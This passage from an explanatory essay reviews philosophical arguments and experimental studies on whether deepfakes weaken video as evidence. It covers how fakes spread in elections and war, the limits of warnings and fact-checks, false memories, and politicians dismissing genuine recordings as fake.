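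Rini thinks losing passive regulation would matter more than losing acute correction. Acute correction works only when a camera was running and somebody disputes what happened. The deterrent effect of passive regulation extends to every public event that a camera might have caught, because speakers rarely know in advance what recordings will turn up.

A rough calculation shows how quickly deterrence could fail. Suppose an official would gain something from a lie but would lose ten times as much if a recording convinced the public that it was a lie. There is a 0.30 chance that a recording surfaces. If the public would then believe it with a probability of 0.92, the official has about a 28 per cent chance of paying the price, and the expected loss is nearly three times the gain. If the public would believe it with a probability of only 0.18, the chance drops to about 5 per cent, the expected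 loss is half the gain, and the lie is worth telling. There are as many cameras as before, and the official hasn't yet had to call anything fake. (Whether people do escape blame by calling true recordings fake is a separate question, and researchers have tested it.)

Rini expects the decline to come through "backstop crises", public disputes in which an apparently decisive recording meets a plausible claim that somebody faked it. Rini imagines a tape from late in the 2020 campaign in which Trump seems to collude with Russian agents, and admits that even someone who disliked Trump and thought the charge likely would seriously doubt the tape. Whoever wins such a dispute, people learn that even apparently decisive recordings can be contested, and they view the next one with more suspicion.

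All this is conjecture, and Rini calls the account of these crises speculative and somewhat vague. The claim that people lie less than they did before cameras is also only a suspicion. The paper supports it with examples but no measurements, and politicians told plenty of lies in the age of television. Rini also limits the claim to public events, since most people don't expect anyone to record what they say at home. Even so, the argument identifies a possible loss of honesty among speakers, which the experiments on spotting fakes could not detect because they measured viewers' accuracy.

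### Faked photographs before deepfakes

If convincing fakes can make recordings less valuable as evidence, Photoshop should already have done this to photographs. The philosopher Joshua Habgood-Coote, of the University of Leeds, draws on the work of the historians Mia Fineman and Andie Tucher in *Deepfakes and the epistemic apocalypse* (2023) to show that people have faked photographs for about as long as they have taken them.

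In the United States, William Mumler made "spirit photographs" by exposing the same picture more than once, and much of the public seems to have believed the ghosts were real. After Mumler's trial in 1869, a columnist in the *New York World* asked, "Who, henceforth, can trust the accuracy of a photograph?" and worried about private reputations and the confusion of future historians. Two years later Eugène Appert sold prints of atrocities by the Paris Commune, the revolutionary government that had just fallen. He had posed actors, pasted the heads of real communards onto them and set the figures against photographs of the actual streets. Film-makers used toy boats to fake footage of naval battles in the Spanish-American War of 1898. In the 1920s the *New York Evening Graphic* printed staged scenes it called composographs, many of them sexualised pictures of women. In 1985 a magazine announced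 that digital retouching meant the end of photography as evidence of anything.

Photographs kept their value as evidence despite all this, and Habgood-Coote gives a social explanation. In the 1880s journalists freely invented details to add colour, and "fake" was a neutral name for the technique. By the late 1890s they had begun to present themselves as a profession committed to facts, and "fake" had become an insult. News photographers then did the same, promising not to tamper with their pictures and condemning colleagues who did.

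On this view, a person who believes a press photograph is relying on a practice, which includes the people who design cameras and take, edit and publish pictures, and the rules they enforce on one another. Habgood-Coote compares this to trusting a thermometer, which is sensible only if somebody made and maintained the thermometer properly. Even an unfaked photograph can mislead if manufacturers design the camera or film badly. Until the 1980s, manufacturers set up colour film to reproduce white skin accurately, and it often lost darker faces in shadow.

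Rini holds that a recording gives viewers something close to perception, while a painting gives them only the painter's word. Rini once used a photograph to check a painting of a Sicilian temple that looked wrong to someone who had been there. Rini thinks deepfakes would reduce recordings to the level of paintings. Habgood-Coote replies that recordings never had this special status, because viewers always depended on other people's good conduct. On this view, deceptive deepfakes break the same rules that people already break when they cut footage misleadingly or pass off old clips as new. Like Fallis, Habgood-Coote treats the harm as a matter of degree. Habgood-Coote also doubts that testimony needs a different kind of evidence to back it up, since many witnesses and documents can be checked against one another.

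Rini anticipated the point about Photoshop and gave four reasons to expect worse from deepfakes. Moving pictures feel more like reality than stills do. Forgers can make so many conflicting videos that people give up trying to work out which to believe. They can also quickly produce footage to support a disputed claim. In 2016 Trump's campaign dismissed a reporter's claim that the campaign manager had grabbed her arm, saying that none of the cameras present had captured it. Journalists then found two videos from different angles, which were convincing because nobody could have forged them overnight. Finally, Rini suggests that photographs remained credible after Photoshop because people could check them against video, but there is no better medium for checking video. When an odd picture of Joe Biden apparently biting his wife's finger circulated in 2019, for example, a journalist looked for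 the video.

Faking is not new, and its history makes a total collapse of trust look unlikely, but that history is a weaker guide to how large the loss will be. Habgood-Coote wrote in 2023 that most deepfakes were unconvincing and that good ones took skill and a large collection of images. *Deepfakes, Shallow Epistemic Graves* also relied on good deepfakes being hard to make. It compares photographs to animal signals, which survive mimicry because sender and receiver share an interest in honesty, some signals are physically hard to fake, faking takes more effort than honesty, and other animals punish cheats. The argument about effort was reasonable in 2022, but by 2026 a free model could take a single picture and in three minutes make a clip that viewers could not tell from real footage.

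People still have reason to trust a picture when the sender shares their interests or could be punished for faking it. Friends who swap holiday pictures have no reason to deceive each other, and a newspaper can sack a photographer who tampers with a picture. But punishment requires knowing who sent the picture. The rules of photojournalism became established among people who could lose their jobs and reputations, and they do little to restrain anonymous accounts.

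*Deepfakes, Shallow Epistemic Graves* gives another reason for calm. Forgers need video to stay believable, because they would gain nothing by faking it if people stopped responding to it. This should keep video from losing all its value when forgers want to be believed, but it doesn't restrain anyone who wants people to believe nothing.

### What a trusted source restores

Harris accepts that fakes can weaken evidence but thinks that others exaggerate the threat. Harris's earlier paper *Video on demand* (2021) argues that a video's power as evidence comes from its source as well as its content. Even the most realistic clip may convince nobody if its source is dubious, while a poor one can persuade people who trust whoever shows it. In the essay *Why deepfakes pose less of a threat than many predict*, Harris compares the problem to Descartes's question of how anyone could tell real experience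 from a dream or a demon's trick. Descartes looked to God for that guarantee, but viewers of video can rely on a reputable news organisation.

The mayor's case shows how much this can achieve. In the worst row of the table, f is 0.15 and an unsourced clip raises belief from 10 to only 18 per cent. Suppose a broadcaster with a reputation to protect investigates every clip before showing it, and airs two-thirds of the genuine ones and one in 50 of the fakes. The chance that it shows the clip is 0.20 if the mayor took the cash and 0.003 if not. The ratio is 67, and belief after the broadcast rises to 88 per cent. Forgers make as many fakes as before, but for this channel f has fallen from 0.15 to 0.003. A signed record of where a file came from might have some of the same effect.

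Fallis can accept every step of this, because the theory predicts that a good source raises the likelihood ratio. The footage that loses value is the footage no trusted source will vouch for. In the example, the broadcaster rejects a third of the genuine clips. If viewers learn that it examined a clip and declined to show it, their belief drops to 7 per cent, lower than before anyone mentioned a video. So a witness whose real footage can't satisfy the broadcaster is worse off than a witness with no footage. Harris concedes in *Real Fakes* that people who restrict themselves to a few channels also miss truths that appear elsewhere.

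Rini also replies, as Habgood-Coote notes, that if viewers believe a video because they trust the broadcaster, they are relying on the broadcaster's word, and the recording no longer provides an independent check on what people say. The reporter who accused Fukuda needed evidence that would stand up against a powerful official's denial. Rini points out that phone videos of police violence against Black Americans provided such evidence for people the public had often refused to believe. People with the least standing are hurt most if recordings need an institution to vouch for them.

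Harris answers that video was never enough evidence on its own. People could always slow a clip down, hire a lookalike or lie about where it came from, and most visual misinformation still consisted of these "cheap fakes" when Harris wrote. Sorell (2022) also argues in *Deepfakes and political misinformation in US elections* that technical quality isn't necessarily what makes visual misinformation believable. This is true, but a lookalike is hard to find and a false caption is often easy to check, so f was low for many scenes that anyone can now generate.

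Corroboration can replace some of the lost value. Two clips of the mayor, each with a ratio of 10, have a combined ratio of 100 if they come from unconnected sources. If the same forger could have made both, they may be worth little more than a single clip, and Harris acknowledges that AI could mass-produce videos that agree with one another. An investigator therefore has to establish that the sources are independent, which is the kind of work done by newsrooms and courts but not by people scrolling through a feed. Harris's argument gives good grounds for rejecting predictions of a general collapse, but it answers Rini's worry about who can still prove what happened to them less well.

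### Justified doubt, excessive doubt and disagreement

A voter who trusts an anonymous clip of a bribe less because such clips have become easy to forge is reasoning well. Doubt becomes excessive when it exceeds the real risk of forgery. If the true value of f for a careful broadcaster is 0.003 and the voter behaves as if it were 0.15, they will think something is 18 per cent likely when the evidence makes it 92 per cent likely. It is also a mistake to suspect every subject equally, since a ribbon-cutting attracts fewer forgers than a bribe, or to treat a suspect clip as proof of innocence. Even where fakes are common, a video of the mayor taking cash is normally still weak evidence of guilt.

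How much proof a viewer needs also depends on what they mean to do. *Deepfakes, Shallow Epistemic Graves* observes that insects can tolerate many flowers without pollen, but a few carnivorous flowers may be enough to put them off. A 53 per cent chance that the mayor took a bribe is enough for a reporter to start asking questions, but not enough to convict. People who ignore everything short of proof will miss much that deserves a closer look. Harris warns that talk of an epistemic apocalypse could cause the paranoia it predicts.

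People find it hard to recognise either kind of doubt in themselves, because most viewers cannot measure f and must rely on their opinion of the source. Suppose two groups both give the bribe a 10 per cent chance, then see the same video on the same channel. One group thinks the channel checks its footage and puts f at 0.003. The other thinks the channel will show anything and puts f at 0.15. The first group now gives the bribe a 92 per cent chance and the second gives it 18 per cent. At least one group is wrong about the channel, but neither has misread the clip, so a sharper picture would not resolve their disagreement.

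The disagreement can also reinforce itself. Most people are unsure about a channel, so a surprising clip changes their opinion of the channel as well as of the mayor. Suppose the first group is 90 per cent confident that the channel is careful and the second only 10 per cent, with the same two values of f. After the clip, the first group thinks the bribe is 65 per cent likely and the second 20 per cent. Confidence in the channel also falls, from 90 to 64 per cent in the first group and from 10 to 2 per cent in the second, because a careless channel would show a clip like this far more often. If the mayor did take the money, the channel has lost trust by telling the truth. A conviction in court would restore both groups' original confidence in the channel, provided that both accept the court.

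## Whether more convincing fakes produce more false belief

For a fake to mislead people on a large scale, someone has to make it, it has to reach many people, and they have to believe it. To do further harm, it must also change their opinions or actions.

Suppose a forged clip reaches 2 per cent of a country's 50 million voters, 42 per cent of those viewers believe it, and it changes the vote of one believer in 50. That is 8,400 votes. A perfect forgery that convinced every viewer would change 20,000, while the original clip would change 168,000 if it reached 40 per cent of voters. Most fakes have far more room to gain viewers than to gain credibility, so the effect of better forgery software depends heavily on whether convincing fakes also spread further.

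### How much synthetic material people see

Hany Farid, a leading expert on digital forgery, estimates that half of the content widely viewed on the internet is fake, according to CBS News' *Detecting deepfakes, in a world where even reality is suspect*, broadcast in October 2026. This figure is an estimate, not a count, and it depends on what qualifies as fake. A cartoonish clip of a cat driving a bus and a forged video of an air strike might both qualify, but only the air strike video is likely to mislead anyone.

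*Deepfakes in the 2025 Canadian Election* (2025) comes closer to a measurement by identifying synthetic images in posts on X, Reddit and other platforms and examining who posted them and how much attention they got. Most came from obscure accounts and reached few people. The count was broad, since many of the items classed as non-political deepfakes were simple logo edits or overlays. Highly realistic fabricated images were rare but drew more engagement than most kinds of political deepfake. This fits the idea that convincing fakes spread further, though people may have responded to what the images showed rather than how real they looked.

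Counts of political advertising are more exact but cover only a small part of what people see. By mid-October 2026, the Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks American campaign advertising, had found 220 ads made at least partly with AI (Greenwood, 2026, *Political Advertisers Have Spent At Least $137 Million on AI-Generated Ads*). More than 70 per cent of the videos carried no disclosure (Rogelberg, 2026, *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads*). The true number of AI ads is probably higher, because researchers have to recognise the AI material themselves when an ad doesn't disclose it.

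None of these figures measures how much of an ordinary person's feed is synthetic. Farid's estimate covers everything popular online, the Canadian study covers images from one campaign, and the American count covers paid advertising. They don't contradict one another, but combining them into a single rate would be misleading.

### The argument that demand is the limit

Felix Simon, Sacha Altay and Hugo Mercier argued in 2023 that fears about AI misinformation were overblown. They wrote that the internet already held more falsehoods than anyone could read, and that people who wanted them could easily find them. Additional falsehoods would mostly go unseen, because people had limited attention and most got their news from mainstream sources. More convincing fakes would add little, since a real photograph with a misleading caption already deceived people well enough. Simon and Altay took a similar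 view in a later review of AI and elections.

Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan examined 78 election deepfakes from 2024. They found no intent to deceive in about half of them, and thought that people could have made the deceptive ones cheaply without AI. *Generative Propaganda* (2025), a study of India and Taiwan, also found that deception was not the main purpose or effect of AI in political communication. Indian creators wanted to persuade people, which they could do with a recognisable fake. They often made their use of AI obvious, which reduced their legal and reputational risks.

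*Generative Propaganda* also gives a reason to think that production costs matter. AI helped people work across languages and media, and avoid detection by humans and software. A propagandist who could previously afford to write in only one language can now write in 20, and some of those audiences may have seen much less misinformation before.

### Elections and war since 2025

The sceptics' evidence comes mostly from older generators, and the American midterms of November 2026 offer a newer test. Campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads, more than 3,000 times as much as in the 2024 election cycle (Deck, 2026, *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms*). The 2024 total must have been less than about $62,000.

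In an earlier count, *We've tracked $80M of spending on almost 170 AI‑generated political ads* (Franz and Ridout, 2026) found average spending of about $470,000 per ad. A generated clip costs very little by comparison, which supports the sceptics' point that reaching voters is still the expensive part. But cheap production clearly changed what campaigns paid to show voters.

Some of these ads were not deceptive and used AI in place of stock footage, though Rogelberg also describes a fabricated monologue by a Texas Senate candidate. Political Wire's *$137 Million in AI-Generated Ads Flood the Midterms* (2026) quotes a New York Times report that Republican advertisers used AI to show their opponents next to polarising Democrats such as Hillary Clinton. A viewer who knows such a picture is fake can still come to associate the two politicians. Spending figures can't show whether the ads changed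 votes, and without AI, the same campaigns would probably have bought other attack ads.

Fakes can spread without an advertising budget during a war. In June 2025, while Israel and Iran were exchanging strikes, the BBC's fact-checking team, BBC Verify, found many AI-generated videos of the fighting. The three most viewed fake videos it identified had more than 100 million views combined. By contrast, the March 2022 deepfake of Volodymyr Zelensky telling Ukrainians to surrender was so poor that it was unlikely to fool many people.

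One person can account for several views, and some of those viewers must have recognised the fakes. Even so, the argument from demand may itself explain why wars are different. In the first hours after a strike, millions of people want to see what happened, and little genuine footage is available. Anyone who can produce a plausible clip within minutes can meet that demand.

Some fakes need to deceive only one person to succeed. Cavedon-Taylor (2025), in *Deepfakes and Democracy*, describes how fraudsters in 2019 used a cloned voice to imitate the head of a British energy company on the telephone and persuaded an employee who knew the executive to transfer $243,000. In January 2024, about 20,000 people in New Hampshire received a robocall in which a fake Joe Biden urged them to skip the state's primary. The robocall could have changed the result only by deceiving thousands of people, and no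 one has shown that it did.

### Fake video compared with fake text

Experts tend to fear video most, though experiments give less reason to single it out. *Experts Disagree on How to Fight AI Disinformation* (2026) reports a survey in which experts gave video deepfakes an average threat rating of 6.19, compared with 5.91 for audio, 5.74 for images and 5.57 for text.

In the autumn of 2020, Barari, Lucas and Munger tested 5,724 Americans for *Political Deepfakes Are as Credible as Other Fake Media*. They worked with a professional actor to invent a scandal about Elizabeth Warren, then a recent presidential candidate, and placed it in a simulated Facebook feed among real stories. Some participants saw the scandal as a deepfake video, while others heard it as audio or read it as text. The video and the text each deceived 42 per cent, and the audio deceived 44 per cent, according to WashU's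 *Political deepfake videos no more deceptive than other fake news, research finds*. The video made people dislike Warren more, but not significantly more than the other fakes or an ordinary attack ad did.

In a second test, the same people tried to pick out the deepfakes among eight news clips. Only 21 per cent identified a short fake of Hillary Clinton making an uncontroversial point about tax, but 89 per cent spotted one of Donald Trump announcing his resignation. Lucas concluded that the more scandalous a deepfake is, the less people believe it. If so, forgers face a trade-off between damage and believability, though a fake video of bribery by an official whom voters already suspect might be both damaging and believable.

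*Deepfakes as a Democratic Threat* (Dan, 2025) found, in an experiment with 2,085 people, that fake videos suggesting a sex, corruption or prejudice scandal substantially damaged reputations, while text-only fakes did not. Barari and colleagues' comparison used a scandal about one famous politician, so the advantage of video may depend on the accusation and the target.

More elaborate fakes did not reliably do more political damage in an Irish experiment by Gillian Murphy and colleagues, which Hedrih (2025) describes in *Homemade political deepfakes can fool voters*. The researchers asked an undergraduate with no special training to make the most convincing political deepfakes he could, then showed 443 people false stories about two politicians. A higher-quality deepfake of Simon Harris, made with a paid service, lowered people's willingness to vote for him by 23 per cent, while an audio-only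 fake lowered it by 31 per cent. The deepfakes of Mary Lou McDonald had no effect on voting intentions.

All three studies used software that is now dated, and fakes have since become harder to spot. In a Utah Valley University study released in 2024, people already rated deepfake videos as at least as credible as real ones, and almost 60 per cent of those who saw a deepfake thought it was real, according to KSL's *AI deepfake media can sway public opinion as effectively as real media*. But a fake that passes for genuine footage will probably persuade people only about as well as genuine footage does, so if a true video of a scandal changes few minds, a perfect forgery of it probably won't change many more.

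People can also think less of a politician because of a video they don't believe. In 2021, Michael Hameleers and colleagues at the University of Amsterdam showed over 3,000 American and Dutch adults either a real speech or a deepfake. The American deepfake showed Nancy Pelosi sympathising with the rioters who stormed the Capitol, and the Dutch one showed a moderate Christian Democrat attacking immigrants. Petrova (2026) reports in *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations even when viewers realize they are fake* that people found both fakes much less believable than the real speeches, but their opinions of the politicians still fell. The drop was largest among the politicians' own supporters. Seeing the Pelosi video twice lowered opinions of her further without making the video more believable.

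The damage had mostly faded within a week, and the Pelosi video did not increase sympathy for the riot. Releasing a new fake every few days might prevent the recovery, but the experiment didn't test that. A single fake released the night before a vote could influence the result even if its effect faded soon afterward.

### What remains after a warning

Clark and Lewandowsky (2026), in *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, tested whether people can disregard a video once they know it is fake. They invented a local official, John Carter, and made a deepfake in which he seemed to admit taking a bribe. Viewers rated his guilt on a scale from −3 (definitely not guilty) through 0 (impossible to say) to +3 (definitely guilty).

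The second of their three experiments had 275 American participants. One group watched a version in which slot machine noise drowned out the confession, and their ratings averaged −0.29. The average was 2.14 among viewers who saw the deepfake without a warning, and 0.62 among those who first read a notice saying that this particular video was a deepfake. The warning removed a little over 60 per cent of the video's effect.

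A genuine video of an actor performing the same script scored 2.18, so the deepfake was already about as persuasive as real footage, and greater realism would have added almost nothing. The third experiment, in 2024, used newer software to generate a vegan influencer's confession to eating a burger, and the result was similar. Without a warning, 88 per cent of the deepfake's viewers and 83 per cent of the real version's viewers believed the confession because of what they saw in the video. After a specific warning, 56 per cent of the deepfake's viewers still did.

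In the bribery experiment, 47 viewers received a warning and then agreed that the deepfake was fake. Their ratings of Carter's guilt still averaged 0.43, and 21 of them relied on the video to conclude that he was guilty.

Some of this may be reasonable. The group seems to have included people who answered only "maybe" when asked whether the video was fake. Someone who is 70 per cent sure that a confession is a forgery should still allow for the 30 per cent chance that it is genuine. The task was also odd, as Clark and Lewandowsky acknowledge. People judged an invented man from a deepfake in an invented story, and some may have treated the confession as part of the plot. Real voters know something about the politician in a video and can look for other evidence.

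Spearing, Norgard and colleagues (2026) used a different kind of accusation and a much larger sample in *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings*. In each of two experiments, 1,250 people in Britain read a briefing about a fictional hit-and-run. Most then watched a deepfake of a witness who named a local politician as the driver. A warning that the video had "been flagged as a deepfake", and that its content was therefore likely to be false, lowered viewers' ratings of the politician's guilt, but those ratings stayed well above those of people who had read only the briefing.

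The researchers expected people to dismiss the witness more readily if she seemed less credible. They predicted that an Indian accent would make her less convincing to British viewers, but it made her more convincing, perhaps because the viewers were worse at noticing flaws in an unfamiliar accent. In the second experiment, some people heard that the witness was a respected doctor and others that she had fraud convictions. Even with both the warning and the fraud convictions, the video still had about half the effect it had when the witness was a respected doctor and there was no warning.

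The briefing named no other suspect, so anyone who rejected the video no longer knew who had been driving. Spearing and colleagues suggest that the accusation persisted because it filled that gap. If they are right, a correction should work better when it also says what did happen, though they didn't test this.

Warnings may do more to deter people from watching a deepfake than to make it less persuasive to those who watch. *Deepfake-Warnung* (Wannenmacher, 2026) summarises four experiments by Chen and colleagues, in which 7,107 people were less likely to choose a deepfake video to watch or share if it was labelled. Those who did watch found its arguments about AI regulation just as persuasive with the label as without. They weren't necessarily mistaken, because an argument can be sound whoever appears to make it. The same reasoning wouldn't apply to a forged confession, which is worthless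 as evidence of a crime.

Evidence on fact-checks is mixed. In Hameleers's experiments, point-by-point corrections made people believe the deepfakes even less but did not repair the politicians' reputations. Dan found that journalists' fact-checks could reduce the damage. The Pelosi and Dutch videos were so out of character that few viewers believed them in the first place, which left little false belief to correct. Corrections might help more with a plausible scandal.

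### Altered pictures and false memories

A fake may also change what people think they remember. *Un experimento del MIT demuestra cómo la IA puede manipular* (Montoro, 2026) describes a study in which researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology showed 200 people 24 photographs of everyday scenes, including a wedding and a street. After a break, some people saw the same photographs again and others saw AI-altered versions. Everyone then took a test on the originals.

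*Synthetic Human Memories* (2024), the paper on the experiment, reports the average number of false memories out of a possible 12:

| What people saw after the break | False memories |
|---|---|
| The original photographs | 2.3 |
| AI videos made from the original photographs | 2.8 |
| Photographs that AI had altered | 3.8 |
| AI videos made from the altered photographs | 4.6 |

The altered videos doubled the number of errors, and people who saw altered material were also more confident in their false memories. But these people saw two versions of each scene in one session and may have confused them, which is easier than remembering a scene they never saw. Nobody in the study had taken part in the photographed events, so we can infer little from the result about whether a fake could change someone's memory of their own wedding.

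In the Irish study, some participants claimed to remember a political event that never took place. Six per cent did so after reading a false story, 14 per cent after an ordinary audio or video deepfake, and 25 per cent after the higher-quality version. This is some of the best evidence that more convincing fakes produce more false belief. But when the researchers asked directly, more than three-quarters of participants could identify the false story as fake, so some of the "memories" may have been guesses that people gave up once they had a reason to think about them.

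People can form false memories without seeing fake pictures. *Flawed AI Summaries Distort Eyewitness Memory* (Neuroscience News, 2026) describes a study by researchers at Georgetown University and the University of Washington in which misleading AI-written summaries of a video cut eyewitness accuracy from 84 to 45 per cent. The experiment differs too much from the MIT one for a direct comparison, but inaccurate text about a real video can evidently do a great deal of harm to memory.

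### Voters who rely little on evidence

Dan Cavedon-Taylor, a philosopher at the Open University, offers a less comforting explanation of why deepfakes have not visibly changed elections. He notes that pornographic deepfakes harmed women almost as soon as the technology appeared, while predictions of election chaos kept failing. In 2023, Ron DeSantis's presidential campaign circulated fake pictures of Trump embracing Anthony Fauci, the government doctor whom many Republicans disliked. DeSantis dropped out about six months later and endorsed Trump. Cavedon-Taylor also cites a review of political deepfakes in ten other countries in 2023, which concluded that they had little effect on results.

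Cavedon-Taylor rejects the reply that political deepfakes were not yet good enough, because cloned voices were already fooling people who knew the speaker, and a rough video can still mislead someone glancing at a phone. He suggests that deepfakes matter little because evidence matters little in politics. Voters expect politicians to spin and lie, so they treat most political information with suspicion. They also often hold political beliefs because their friends do, and few want to take the time to check the facts.

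Cavedon-Taylor then considers what would happen if reformers made politicians more honest, perhaps by penalising lies or making it easier to remove liars from office. Voters would have more reason to believe what they saw and heard about politics. Forgers could exploit that trust, so they would have a stronger incentive to make fakes. He concludes that deepfakes are a reason against making politics more truthful, but he doesn't claim that this reason outweighs the benefits of reform, and he presents the danger only as a possibility.

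Cavedon-Taylor argues that reforming politics would not be enough to deal with deepfakes, because they need different remedies from political lying. Voters can punish a lying politician, but not an anonymous forger abroad. Honest politicians could deny a fake, but he thinks they would need extraordinary credibility for both sides to believe them over what looks like a recording. Software might identify the fake, but viewers could still associate the politician with what it showed. Hameleers's results support this last point, at least for a few days.

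Part of Cavedon-Taylor's explanation is now out of date. He wrote that political deepfakes were rare because they weren't worth the effort, and that crude edits and memes could create the same associations more easily. The money spent in the 2026 midterms shows that campaigns now consider AI material worth promoting. His evidence that deepfakes are harmless is also weaker than it looks. DeSantis could have lost even if the pictures had won him some votes, and a review of election results would probably miss a fake that changed 8,400 votes.

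The argument about reform also assumes that trusting politicians more and weighing evidence better go together. Voters who cared more about evidence would want to know who had released a clip and whether anyone else had filmed the event. They would believe a well-sourced recording more readily, but might be harder to fool with an anonymous one. The danger Cavedon-Taylor describes is greatest if politicians become more honest and voters start trusting whatever they see without getting better at checking its source.

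## Dismissing true recordings as fake

Suppose a genuine clip shows a mayor taking an envelope of cash. The mayor could apologise, explain the money away or wait for people to lose interest. The mayor could also lie and say that somebody made the clip with AI. If the lie preserves support that the mayor would have lost by telling the truth, the mayor has benefited from what Chesney and Citron called the liar's dividend.

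A mayor who dismisses a damaging clip as fake may only need to leave voters unsure, not prove that it is a forgery. The claim is more plausible now that convincing fakes are easy to make. But a guilty mayor would make it as readily as an innocent one, so voters should learn very little from the denial alone. Researchers can test whether voters treat it that way.

### Two ways a denial can work

Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2024) distinguish two strategies for dismissing true recordings as fake in *The Liar's Dividend*. In the first, which they call "informational uncertainty", the accused politician says that nobody can know what to believe any more. In 2017, when pictures of police violence in Catalonia spread around the world, Spain's foreign minister, Alfonso Dastis, said he had seen "fake photos that date back to 2012" and asked for patience. A remark like that can be true of a few photographs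 and still cast doubt on all the others. The strategy works on people who want to know the truth, have heard that fakes are common and can't easily check. Schiff and colleagues expected it to sway independents most, because they have no party loyalty to guide them.

The second strategy, "oppositional rallying", blames the story on the politician's enemies. Also in 2017, audio tapes surfaced of an American mayor, Jim Fouts, insulting women and Black people. Fouts called them "phony, engineered tapes" and said opponents had released them to hijack a Martin Luther King Day ceremony. Experts confirmed that the tapes were real. Rallying relies less on an audience's reasoning and more on its loyalty. Supporters who dislike what they have heard want a reason to stay, and the politician gives them one. They may believe the accusation or repeat it because it helps their side.

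Some people dismiss authentic recordings as fake even before the politician denies them. In Barari and colleagues' detection test, participants often mistook authentic videos for deepfakes when the videos showed a politician from their own party in a scandal. *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes*, a study of wartime Sudan, similarly describes how people can reject unwelcome but accurate information by assuming that it is a deepfake.

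### Five experiments with American adults

Schiff and colleagues tested both strategies on 15,287 American adults between February 2021 and November 2022. Each participant learned about a real scandal in which one of four former politicians, two Democrats and two Republicans, had said something offensive or embarrassing. The researchers' later article, *Watch out for false claims of deepfakes, and actual deepfakes* (2024), identifies one of the politicians as Todd Akin, a Republican whose comments both parties had condemned.

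Some participants watched a clip of about ten seconds, and others read a transcript of it. Most then saw a response that the researchers had written in the politician's name, and the rest saw none. The uncertainty version included the line "you can't know what's true these days with so much misinformation out there". The rallying version said that the politician's opponents would say anything, but supporters knew who was on their side. Participants then rated whether they would support, defend, vote for and donate to the politician. The table gives changes in the combined score in standard deviations, compared with no response unless otherwise stated.

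| Date | Participants | Scandal shown as | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2021 | 2,503 | Text or video | Text: up 0.19 (uncertainty) and 0.15 (rallying). Video: no significant change |
| Spring 2021 | 2,518 | Text | Up 0.08 (uncertainty), on the border of statistical significance |
| October 2021 | 2,996 | Text | Up 0.10 (uncertainty) compared with an apology |
| November 2022 | 4,432 | Text or video | Text: up 0.24 (uncertainty) and 0.21 (rallying). Video: up 0.14 (rallying only) |
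| November 2022 | 2,838 | Text | Belief that the politician made the remark fell from 44% to 36% (uncertainty) and 35% (rallying) |

Across the four studies that used silence as the comparison, the uncertainty response raised support after a text report by 0.17 standard deviations, and the rallying response raised it by 0.21. In the first study, 44 per cent of people who read about the scandal and saw no reply said they would not support the politician, compared with 32 to 34 per cent of those who read either reply.

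Contrary to the researchers' expectations, both strategies worked across party lines. Rallying raised support by 0.28 standard deviations in the politician's own party and 0.17 in the opposing one. But support in the opposing party started so low that, on average, its members only moved from strongly rejecting the politician to rejecting them. Few people who still reject a politician are likely to change their vote.

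The reason the replies worked is less clear. In the last study, participants were asked whether the politician "really said" the words, and fewer thought so after a denial. Earlier studies used a vaguer question about whether people believed the story and found no significant change. Some participants may have still believed the report but forgiven the politician, perhaps because they liked seeing someone stand up to the press.

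The replies did not reduce general trust in the media compared with silence. That is mildly reassuring, but each participant saw only one or two denials, and trust was already low, since no more than a third of participants who saw no denial said they trusted the media. Years of such claims from many politicians could have a different effect.

### Apologies, plain denials and fact-checks

The October 2021 study compared the uncertainty response with an apology and with a plain denial that didn't mention misinformation. Blaming misinformation won the politician more support than apologising. The plain denial fell in between, and the researchers could not statistically distinguish it from either.

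This is a problem for the theory, because if "I never said that" works about as well as "you can't trust anything these days", the politician may just be benefiting from lying, as politicians did long before deepfakes. Schiff and colleagues accept that possibility, but suggest that widespread misinformation could also make plain denials more effective than they used to be. Their experiment could not test this. Both kinds of denial left people trusting the media slightly less than an apology did, probably because a politician who apologises confirms that the reporters were right.

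The text results are also weak evidence about synthetic media, because inventing a quotation doesn't require AI. The researchers had removed signs of which outlet the story came from, such as the news banners on the videos, so that people would react to the politician. Real reports carry the name of a newspaper or broadcaster, which should make a denial harder to believe for people who trust the outlet and easier for people who don't.

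A fact-check can apparently cancel the politician's gain in support. In the spring 2021 study, some participants read the uncertainty response and then a statement rejecting it, and their support for the politician was about the same as if there had been no response. Williamson concludes in *How politicians' claims of "fake news" undermine political accountability* that fact-checking "effectively eliminates" the dividend. The evidence is weaker than that wording suggests, because the gain in this study was only 0.08 SD without a fact-check. Participants also read the fact-check straight after the denial, whereas a real one may come days later and miss many of the people who heard the politician. The study can't show whether a fact-check would restore belief in a genuine video, because it used only text.

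### Whether video is still hard to deny

Schiff and colleagues found that denial mostly failed against video. In February 2021, neither denial strategy produced a significant gain among people who had watched the clip. They had expected video to be harder to dismiss than text, but not that the denials would fail altogether.

By November 2022, rallying had started to work against video too, though uncertainty still had not. Any of three differences from the first test could explain the change: more people knew about deepfakes, with the share who had never heard of them down from 22 to 8 per cent; the second test took place just after the midterm elections, when party feeling was high; and it used a different pool of participants. The wording may also have mattered. The politician called a text report false but called a video a deepfake, which requires the audience to believe that somebody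 went to the trouble of making one.

That trouble has shrunk considerably since 2022. Viewers in the DF26 test called 24 per cent of genuine clips fake even though no one had denied them, so a politician who dismisses a real recording as a deepfake today has some doubt to build on. Schiff and colleagues wrote in 2024 that such claims might become more effective as awareness of deepfakes grew.

An experiment in Germany gives some support to that prediction. In *Deepfake! A Liar's Dividend for Audiovisual Material* (Grohmann, Halle and Appel, 2026), 182 people, most of them students, watched a genuine clip of one of two American state politicians, Dade Phelan or Robin Comey, slurring their words during a speech. They were asked to imagine finding the clip on social media with a claim that the speaker was drunk. They then read either an apology from the politician or a statement that the video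 was a deepfake.

People who read the deepfake claim rated the politician's leadership 1.2 points higher on a seven-point scale, a difference of about one standard deviation. They were also more inclined to think the video was manipulated. For the Phelan clip, belief that the video was manipulated averaged 4.1 after an apology, close to "undecided", and 5.2 after the deepfake claim. As in the American experiments, the lie did not lower general trust in the media.

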